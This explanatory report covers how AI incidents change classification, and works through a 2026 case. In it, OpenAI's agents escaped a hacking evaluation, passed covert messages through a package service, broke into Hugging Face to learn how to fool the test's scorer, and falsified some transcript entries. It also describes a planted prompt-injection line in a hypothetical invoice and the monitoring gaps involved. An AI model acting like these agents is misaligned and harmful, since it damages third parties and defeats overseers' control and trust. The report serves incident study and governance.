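# Planning responses to AI incidents that change character as they unfold

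## What an AI incident is and how one changes character

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or use causes harm or breaks the limits that people have set for the system. Examples include a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose and a criminal committing fraud by using a voice generator to imitate a company's director. Responding to an AI incident is in most ways like responding to any other emergency. People have to notice it, take charge, stop the harm and inform those outside. Emergency planners usually begin by sorting events into kinds, because the kind of event determines who takes charge. Health authorities deal with disease, accident investigators with plane crashes, and security teams with computer network break-ins.

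Some emergencies stop fitting the category that planners assigned them. Doctors may treat an outbreak as ordinary food poisoning for a week before anyone suspects a poisoner, and by then the kitchen staff have scrubbed away the evidence the police need. AI incidents are especially prone to this because the same unwanted action can come from a fault in the AI system, a user who wanted it, or an outsider who tampered with something the system read, and the traces may look much alike in the first hours. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that between May and September 2026, leading developers disclosed a series of events in which their AI agents went beyond what their operators had approved. A systematic search found 22 incident reports from those months.

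### Models, agents and the people around them

The definitions in this paragraph roughly follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions, and most models today learn to do this from data. A model's weights are the numbers it learns, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, to make something people can use. An evaluation is a systematic test, before or after release, of what a model can do and how it might fail.

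An agent is an AI system that plans towards a goal and acts on its surroundings over many steps with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists examples of such actions, including creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents. A developer is the organisation that builds a model or system. A deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, such as a hospital or a bank, and may never have access to the model's weights. An operator is whoever runs an agent and sets its task. During an evaluation, the operator is often the developer.

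### Incident, near miss, crisis, owner

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts an event as an incident only if it has harmed people's health, their rights, property, the environment or the running of critical infrastructure. It classes an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), as a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, uses a broader definition. Its editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so a case can enter the collection before anyone has proved what happened.

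Legislators have mostly avoided the general term "AI incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main legal texts and finds that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already occurred. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, also covers one kind of event without harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially raise the risk of catastrophe. An agent that leaves its test environment and hurts nobody may therefore be reportable under one law but not the other.

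The same disagreement changes what counts as a near miss, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Safety engineering uses loss as the criterion. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a near miss as an unplanned and unacceptable event that led to no loss but could have done so under different conditions. The harmless escape is a near miss under that definition. If breaking a limit is enough to make an incident, the escape is already an incident, and a near miss is an attempt that a last barrier stopped.

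A crisis arises when a serious threat forces authorities to act urgently, under strain, and without fully knowing what they face. Most incidents never become crises. The term describes the responders' situation more than the amount of damage, so a crisis can begin before much damage is done. The OECD has a separate term, "AI disaster", for the most damaging incidents. techUK, a British technology trade association, summarises the term as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

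The owner of an incident is the team, company or agency responsible for the response at a given moment. Ownership tends to follow from classification, so a wrong or outdated classification can leave the wrong party in charge. Ownership of an AI incident is often unclear even when everyone agrees on the facts. In a bulletin on its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

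### The control incident

In October 2026 NIST published a definition for cases in which an agent itself goes wrong, together with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government secrets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The definition appears in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide built around ten practices. The guide uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) and most other writing on the subject use "frontier AI" or "advanced AI". The term is recent. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides shown at NIST's workshop in May, still used "AI" throughout, but by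 November NIST was calling the same event a workshop on SI incidents.

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. These measures set the limits of the task or allow humans to oversee it. An incident need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the organisation, and it can happen while the developer is still building or evaluating the agent. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

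Much of the definition's meaning is in two footnotes. One explains how a control incident relates to the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines, roughly, as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while an information system or the information in it is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's computers without being directed to. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to recent such cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But an agent can cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine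 without permission.

The other footnote defines an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, or deliberately builds a hidden flaw into the model, the agencies treat the resulting acts as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is evaluating an agent that sorts suppliers' invoices inside a test network. On Monday the agent emails a batch of invoices to an address outside the company, which its instructions forbid. The evaluation team records a control incident, takes charge of it, suspends the agent and starts to investigate what in its training could have produced this behaviour. On Wednesday an engineer finds a line in one of the invoices that tells any AI program processing the file to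 forward the batch. An outsider put it there. Nothing about the emails has changed, but the agent turns out to have had an instruction to send them, so the event no longer meets the definition of a control incident. It is now a cybersecurity incident with the developer's system as the target. The investigation moves from the agent's training to who wrote the line and what else that supplier sent, and the security team has a better claim to lead it than the evaluation team.

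NIST's plans in May would have handled the two versions of this event separately. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories, each with its own workstream. The first covers attacks on AI, including adversarial inputs, with "AI as the object". The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, with "AI as the subject", and includes a criminal's use of a model as a tool. The later definition of a control incident excludes that case whenever the operator directed the act.

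There is a good argument for excluding attacks from control incidents. Blocking outsiders is a different repair from correcting an agent's own tendencies, and anyone counting how often agents misbehave unprompted would want to leave attacks out. Yet an agent that obeys a stranger's instruction in an invoice plainly has a weakness of its own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates system factors, contextual factors and the agent's cognitive errors, and treats the errors as the nearest cause but one that arises from the other two. All three are present in the invoice case, so calling the planted instruction the cause is partly a decision about what to fix first. The exclusion also applies to each act separately. If the instruction asked only for the batch, and the agent went on to delete the record of having sent it, the deletion is still a control incident because nobody instructed it.

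### Four things that can change

An incident changes character when its cause, kind of harm, responsible body or jurisdiction shifts partway through, or when responders change their beliefs about any of these. The four attributes often change together, but one can change without the others. Reclassification is the formal decision that may follow, sometimes hours or months later.

In the invoice case the cause changed, but the kind of harm can change too. For example, a medical chatbot might begin showing patients each other's records while its engineers are correcting its wrong answers. The incident would then involve harm to privacy as well as bodily harm, though a single faulty update may have caused both. Such a change can shorten the time available for reporting. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives a company 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone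 has died, and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The responsible body can change even when the cause and harm stay the same. Under EU law, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports a serious incident to the European Commission's AI Office, whereas other providers report to a national authority. If investigators learn that a hospital tool runs on its maker's own model rather than a rival's, the case moves to the AI Office. Finally, the jurisdiction, meaning whose law applies, can change. Investigators may find that an agent working for a firm in one country altered records on a server in another, and the second country's authorities then become involved alongside the first's. Pustozerova and colleagues regard the handling of agents that operate across several jurisdictions as an open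 question, both legally and technically.

### A change in the event or a change in what people know

On Wednesday, in the invoice case, an engineer read a line that had been there since before Monday, so the event itself had not changed. It would have changed if the outsider had used the stolen bank details on Tuesday to empty an account, because that would have added a new harm, at a new time, with a new victim.

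When the event itself changes, the earlier diagnosis may still have been right at the time, and the responders' job is to deal with what is new. If they instead learn that their diagnosis was mistaken, they have to review what they did under it, what they told people, and what evidence they let go because it did not seem to matter. A useful log therefore records both when each important fact became true and when someone learned it.

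Sometimes the knowledge comes too late to use. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period can run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. New knowledge can also be wrong. One of the classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues review has annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential", which leaves room to correct the record again.

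### What a change of character is not

Escalation here means more of the same harm, though officials also use the word for passing a matter upwards. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing fake images of people without their consent, output peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. They judge that a single image might rate as moderate harm and all of them together as severe. The harm grew vastly in scale, but its cause and kind did not change. If such growth crosses a threshold at which another body takes the lead, however, the incident has also changed character.

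In a cascade, one failure causes others. For example, a bad update stops a hospital's scheduling tool, which leaves wards short of staff, which delays operations. A cascade may stay within one kind of harm and one owner. It changes the incident's character only when one of the failures falls in a different field, as it does here when a software fault puts patients at risk.

A slowly building crisis is harder to identify because it has no clear start. Gomez and colleagues call continuing, low-level harms spread over large populations "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They tested their eight escalation criteria on ten incidents and found the criteria reliable for sudden, severe events in which the AI's part was identifiable. Standing conditions either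 meet such criteria all the time or never meet them. The researchers argue that a jump in the rate of harm would be a better signal, but the rate might jump only because the company has started counting cases properly.

A simple labelling error is the related case most easily confused with a change in knowledge. It occurs when someone picks the wrong label from a menu even though the available evidence made the right one clear. The test is whether a competent person with the same evidence at the same time would have chosen the same label. If so, the label was reasonable and the knowledge has since changed. Some cases fall between the two because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently.

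If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate to ten customers on Monday and to ten thousand by Friday, the incident has only escalated. If the bank also learns on Friday that a dismissed employee had altered the documents the chatbot relies on, its understanding of the cause has changed, although the cause itself has not, and the police may now have a part in the response.

In the last case, an agent under evaluation escapes its test environment and, an hour later, breaks into a company abroad. For the developer, if it was watching, the event itself has changed. A control incident under one country's law is now also a cybersecurity incident with a victim and a second jurisdiction, though the cause is the same. The company sees an intruder and assumes a criminal. When it learns that the intruder was software being tested, its knowledge of the cause changes, although nothing new has happened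 on its network.

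## One incident under several labels: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

Something close to that last case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. Agents running on those models got out of their test environment, which nobody had told them to do, and broke into Hugging Face. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on public sale. The other was a research model for internal use only, and its agents did most of the intruding. Hugging Face took the intruder for an outside attacker, and OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

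OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of who knew what. But OpenAI had the most to lose, and the outside researchers who looked into the incident were not asked to examine the company's response. Hugging Face's side comes mainly from its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI seldom gives the words its staff used at the time, so several of the labels below are inferred from what they did.

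| Date (2026) | What people saw | What they took it for | Who held it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with other agents, and forbidden internet access | Odd behaviour during research | An internal team at OpenAI | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a running evaluation | Activity that belonged to the test | OpenAI's on-call response staff | Advised that stopping the run was not required |
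| 4–5 July | An internal service failed; responders then found that someone had taken control of it | An outage, then a security incident | OpenAI's incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, began a rebuild |
| 6–7 July | A flaw in the service's software | A problem for the software's maker to fix | OpenAI's security team | Reported the flaw on 6 July; OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July |
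| 11–13 July | An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | An attack by an unknown party using AI agents | Hugging Face's security team | Removed the intruder, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials |
| 16 July | The results of Hugging Face's first analysis | The same, with the model still unknown | Hugging Face | Published a notice, having told law enforcement |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's notice | A supplier's breach | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the breach had touched OpenAI's data |
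| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's research systems | An internal incident, unconnected with Hugging Face | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Probably the same incident | Both companies | Compared evidence; OpenAI blocked the evaluation entirely |
| 21 July | The matched evidence | An "unprecedented cyber incident" that OpenAI's models had caused | OpenAI, working with Hugging Face | OpenAI told the public |
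| 23–29 July | Copies of the research model still in use | A model that was itself the hazard | OpenAI | Shut down the model family and locked away its weights |

### Three warnings before the intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program. OpenAI ran it with the usual blocks on hacking switched off to find out the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work isolated from one another and the internet, but they could install software through an internal service, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. From May onwards, agents in training and testing misused this service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

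An internal team, which OpenAI does not name, noticed some of this in late May. At about the same time, agents in a separate research project used strangers' exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July intrusion. But OpenAI's agents were using outsiders' accounts without permission more than five weeks before the company opened a security incident on 5 July, and a closer look in May might have revealed this.

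When the alert came on 27 June, agents had controlled the package service for about a day. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe software, so an alert about probing has an innocent explanation. Staff also had a lot to watch. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The Office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) later quoted that passage in a letter to OpenAI.

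OpenAI now describes the June run as one in which agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The wording does not make clear whether the responders understood this at the time or OpenAI added the description afterwards. If they did understand it, two groups inside the company had seen the board before July; otherwise, perhaps only one had. The difference matters because the people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the board.

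### Why the repair fitted the label

The work in early July was good when judged as a response to a software flaw. The agents' heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July. Within about a day, responders recognised a takeover, closed the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt service online. They also preserved the old service's storage, so the evidence survived the repair. JFrog heard about the flaw on 6 July.

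The intruder in this incident was OpenAI's own software, working on tasks that OpenAI had set. Security teams seldom need to ask why an intruder keeps trying to get in, because intruders are normally outsiders whose motives are a matter for the police, and the remedy is to close the way in. Here, the tasks were part of the reason. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the July intrusion. Agents that could not finish a task in the intended way kept looking for another way, and those with the largest computing allowance were the most likely to end up on the board. OpenAI could have changed both the tasks and the allowance, but the label "software flaw" gave no one a reason to do so.

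The label also set the condition for restarting. A team can restart after a software flaw once it has fixed the flaw, but if agents have repeatedly worked their way past their limits, the team needs some reason to think they will not find another route. OpenAI restarted on 7 July with the research model, the unsolved tasks and the reduced safeguards all still in place. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, and had a new message board by that afternoon. The repair to the first flaw held, but the agents' route to Hugging Face depended on a different, previously unknown flaw.

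OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, adds that the rebuild wiped the first message board only as a side effect. The security team had removed the clearest symptom of the agents' behaviour without knowing it was there, so it had no reason to watch for its return. The term "control incident" would have suited the events of late June well, but the US agencies did not publish it until October.

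### What Hugging Face thought it faced

Hugging Face detected the intrusion while OpenAI was unaware of it. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation, and it reconstructed their actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It wrote that the case matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. It did not know which model the agents ran on, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an openly available model with no restrictions.

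Both possibilities assume that someone meant to attack. The notice does not mention the possibility that a developer had switched off its own model's safeguards for a test and lost control of the model. The press adopted the same reading. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as one of the first in which an AI agent had driven a cyberattack.

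Hugging Face may have been closer to the truth in private. After OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected one of the leading AI developers because the agent was so sophisticated. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes the post, which also says that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The notice of 16 July mentions no such suspicion, though, and Delangue may have remembered it more clearly once it was confirmed.

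The mistake probably did Hugging Face little harm. Whoever was behind the agents, it would have had to remove the intruder, rebuild machines, replace credentials and warn its users. Reporting the matter to law enforcement was also reasonable given what it knew, even though a test gone wrong raises different questions of criminal liability. Staff ran into an unexpected problem when they asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone mounting one, so Hugging Face had to use an openly available model on its own machines.

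### How the two investigations met

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, three days before either realised that they were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI had read the notice, which described an intrusion by agents, and got in touch as a customer. A customer asks a supplier whether its data is safe, and has no particular reason to offer evidence of its own. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over one of its services, but nobody appears to have connected that discovery with the notice.

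The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC from OpenAI's own network, where agents were again extending their control. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. The responders knew that an evaluation had gone badly wrong, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, along with an outside account that OpenAI had identified too. OpenAI staff described this exchange at a security conference on 5 August, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies it as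 the moment the company understood what it had done.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) was the first public relabelling of the incident, from an attack by unknown people to a security incident that OpenAI's models had caused during an evaluation. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI did detect its agents' activity on its own network, but only six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

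Some details changed again within a week. On 28 July, OpenAI said that the "pre-release model" of 21 July was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The company also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

OpenAI's containment steps changed with its understanding of the cause. On 19 and 20 July it focused on the evaluation, ending the running tests, blocking ExploitGym from restarting and cutting the research systems' internet access. From 23 July it treated the model itself as the hazard, in any use. That day staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version that it had missed, and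 it later paused some training of newer models.

By 26 August the company was describing the agents' conduct as misaligned, meaning that the models had pursued goals their developers did not intend. It conceded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In September it applied the same label to an episode involving a wiki, which it confirmed only after Reuters had written about it (Fortune, 2026).

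### Would an earlier label have helped?

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a fault rather than just a possibility.

Intervening in late May could have made the most difference. Willison says training began on 11 June for a new, "highly persistent" model, apparently the one that later led the intrusion. The message board and the route to the internet were still open while it trained. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became much more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model. If someone had treated the May observation as a failure of control and closed the channel, the model itself might have turned out differently. But the evidence was also weakest in May, when the team had seen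 an agent leaving notes and some connections that the rules forbade. Models often try to cheat on their tasks, so many competent people would have treated these signs as a curiosity.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the outage, but it would not by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in came from runs that began after the restart.

A different label would therefore have mattered most to the decision to restart. If the leaders of the July response had known what colleagues had seen in May, and perhaps in June, they would have had good reason to ask whether agents that had lost one route would look for another. They could have extended the pause by a few days without being sure of the answer, which would have given someone time to read what the agents had been writing.

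Delangue thinks that analysing agents' logs should have been routine. In early August, he called it "101 of agent monitoring" (Fortune, 2026). He was speaking for the injured party, and by then everyone knew what to look for. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. It now estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

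That estimate is probably generous. OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods on the behaviour from this incident, and a monitor tuned to known events will tend to find them. A cruder monitor might still have been enough, because hundreds of agents were openly discussing how to cheat. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the alert, since on 27 June people looked into an alert and let the run continue.

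Relabelling the incident on 17 July would have been too late to keep the agents out of Hugging Face. But it might have spared Hugging Face three days of looking for the wrong kind of culprit and prevented OpenAI from losing control of its own research cluster on 19 July. Even the right label took time to have its full effect, as the last version of the model was shut down nine days after the credentials were matched.

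Later knowledge overturned the label of 5 July, but the label was reasonable for the people in charge, since the evidence in front of them showed a compromised service with a flaw in it. For the company as a whole it was closer to a mistake, because somebody at OpenAI had held part of the evidence for a better label for more than five weeks.

### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms for an outside study with METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6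 Sol, and they estimate their use was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts they mark. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions about the agents were which models they ran on, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The late May observation therefore falls outside the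 period. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fall within it, but none of the questions covers either decision. Nearly all the information about these events comes from OpenAI.

Working within those limits, the three researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on the research model. The researchers' findings also changed what people believed about the motive. OpenAI had written on 21 July that the models were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

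The researchers openly describe weaknesses in their evidence. They could not run the research model and depended on OpenAI for data, including some 1,300 transcripts, many far too long for a person to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the analysis, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small trials.

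METR had already said that a full inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data, and weeks or months of work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts and let them speak with nine researchers, but did not give them the means to run the main model or trace the behaviour back through its training. They were free to reach their own conclusions, but only on subjects OpenAI had chosen in advance. OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

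### The state attorneys general

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, their states' chief legal officers, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Iowa's Brenna Bird led the group, and *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) identifies all fifteen as Republicans. OpenAI had called the event a cyber incident, but the attorneys general treated it as misconduct by a company that might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

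They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including everything about how it had discovered the intrusion, and warned that courts could penalise it for losing any. They demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked the company to stop all evaluations of this kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Stopping them has a drawback, because developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. But a test that leads to a break-in at another company is itself dangerous, and OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym two weeks before.

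Consumer-protection law does not fit the incident easily. The main model was never on sale, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. A legal case might depend less on the intrusion than on what the company had told the public about its safeguards. The attorneys general also had to work from press reports and the two companies' early statements. In their letter, they describe the agents as trying to steal an answer key, an explanation that Wijk and colleagues revised three weeks later.

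Alabama then went further with *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Office of the Alabama Attorney General, 2026), signed on 20 August under the state's deceptive trade practices law. It contains sixteen requests and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced the subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its account of the June alert. The subpoena's request for all documents on the testing that led to the intrusion is broad enough to cover that alert and the decision to let the run continue.

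Another request requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing. The answer could lead Alabama to whoever noticed the agents in May. OpenAI would also have to compile a list of its internal critics. Less than three weeks earlier, Alabama's attorney general had joined the demand that the company protect them.

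## What crisis research says about emergencies that cross boundaries

For several days in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that the other needed, and nobody was responsible for combining it. Governments have long had similar trouble with epidemics, storms and bank failures. Political scientists call the worst of these events transboundary crises, and have a theory of why the usual ways of dividing responsibility fail in them. They developed it for governments, but much of it also applies to AI incidents.

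### What makes a crisis transboundary

In *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management* (2009), the political scientist Arjen Boin defines a transboundary crisis as an acute threat to several life-sustaining systems or infrastructures at once, when the causes or remedies remain unclear. Such a crisis can cross national borders, spread from one field to another (as when a banking failure endangers carmakers), and have no clear beginning or end. SARS, for example, spread from southern China to at least 37 countries before doctors understood it well. It killed fewer than a thousand people but hurt the travel industry and forced the Chinese authorities to rebuild their crisis management.

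The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify as a transboundary crisis under a definition that requires a threat to a life-sustaining system. *The Transboundary Crisis* (Boin, 2018) describes the idea more loosely, as a crisis that crosses geographical, policy, legal or public–private boundaries and involves many officials, with none clearly in the lead. That description covers far more AI incidents.

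Boin's main example in 2009 is Hurricane Gustav, which struck Louisiana in 2008, three years after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The state prepared for another flood and evacuated the city. New Orleans escaped, but the storm cut off electricity in the state capital, Baton Rouge, for nearly two weeks. Hospitals, petrol stations, shops and banks stopped working. The state's crisis centre was in Baton Rouge, yet officials took days to grasp how badly the city had suffered, and the governor's daily press conferences barely mentioned it. The emergency had become a power failure, and only Entergy, a private electricity company, could fix it. A government facing an AI incident may depend on a developer in the same way, because only the developer can change or stop the model.

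### Four capacities and the problems they answer

In *Managing Transboundary Crises*, Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010) asked what administrative arrangements would help manage crises that cross boundaries. *Managing Crises Collaboratively* (Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues, 2018) summarises their answer as four capacities.

Distributed sense-making means merging conflicting definitions of the problem. Each organization sees part of a crisis and describes it in its own terms, as when OpenAI saw a supplier's breach and Hugging Face saw an outside attack. Sending all the reports to one place does not resolve these conflicts. The US government opened a Homeland Security Operations Center in 2004 with hundreds of specialists and a large budget. When Katrina struck the next year, reports of broken levees were lost there, and federal authorities took more than 24 hours to realize that New Orleans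 was flooded. Boin attributes this failure to specialists who could not turn operational details into something leaders could use. An AI response would need people who can explain to a security team what an odd test result might mean, and to a testing team what a stolen password might mean.

Networked coordination means designing institutions so that separate bodies can cooperate, even when there are many of them and they are unfamiliar with each other. Nohrstedt and colleagues cite counts of 580 organisations in the response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and 1,607 in the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No headquarters could direct them all, and many had never worked together. Boin observes that a response depends heavily on whether the parties have dealt with and trusted each other before, which is why agreed contacts and joint exercises help.

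A crisis can demand more people or equipment than any one body has, or demand them somewhere else. Surge capacity is meant to meet that shortage. A related working paper with the same main title, *Managing Transboundary Crises*, argues that this capacity should include the ability to share and recombine resources quickly, as well as the stock each body owns. Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial AI models refused to help and it had to find another tool during the response.

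The last capacity, formal scaling procedures, clarifies who decides as a response grows. A decision that suits an on-call engineer in the first hour may belong to a company's leaders by the third, and to a public authority by the next day. Without a procedure, the decision tends to stay with the people who first handled it. At OpenAI, a scaling rule could have specified which findings would require someone other than the on-call staff to make the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue. Incident command, which many emergency services use, is one existing set of such rules.

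Ansell and colleagues call their paper exploratory, and later research has done little to test their list of four capacities. Nohrstedt and colleagues reviewed 74 articles on collaboration in crises, published between 1990 and 2016. Most examined how organisations worked together. The review's text gives the share that focused on what the collaboration achieved as 14%, but its chart shows 16 articles, or about 22%. Boin and others later built a survey to measure an organisation's readiness, but according to LSE's *The Rise of Transboundary Crises*, the survey still needs testing against known successes and failures. The four capacities are a sensible list of needs, but nobody yet knows how much difference each one makes.

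### Why coordination and command might both fail

Boin's 2018 article contains the boldest claim in this literature, that the two standard remedies for confused responsibility do not work in a transboundary crisis. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments divide work by field, and each body's authority ends where its field ends.
2. When a problem crosses fields, officials can negotiate who does what (coordination) or place one leader or body above the rest (centralisation).
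3. Negotiation requires officials to know which bodies matter and what authority each has. In a transboundary crisis they do not know this in advance.
4. Negotiating ownership takes time, and a crisis leaves too little of it.
5. Centralisation requires someone with authority over everybody involved. Within a country, the legal conditions for emergency powers can be slow to meet, and governments seldom give such powers to international bodies.
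6. Officials can therefore rely on neither remedy.

Planners can identify some of the relevant bodies in advance, so the claim that nobody knows them is too strong. A planner in Louisiana could have listed the power company Entergy, and an AI developer can list its cloud supplier, its largest customers and the national cybersecurity agency. Boin mentions a Dutch board on which companies and government prepare together for cyber disasters. A list is least useful when the unidentified party caused the trouble. Hugging Face could not look up whose agents had broken in, although a standing contact at each large developer would have let it ask.

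Organizations can save time by settling who will lead the response before a crisis begins, as lead-agency rules do for accidents and attacks. But those rules usually assign the lead by the type of event, so they help least when the type is unclear. The July incident suggests that negotiation can be quick. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face knew they needed each other, they matched their evidence within about a day, even though nobody was in charge of both.

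Centralisation across borders is rare. Boin's two examples are NATO's Article 5, which commits members to collective defence, and the European Central Bank, which gained power during the financial crisis. Article 5 works for a threat that members have defined beforehand, which seriously limits its use when the nature of an event is in dispute. The bank could act, but Boin argues that it did so with hardly any democratic control and lost the support of people who thought its decisions unjust.

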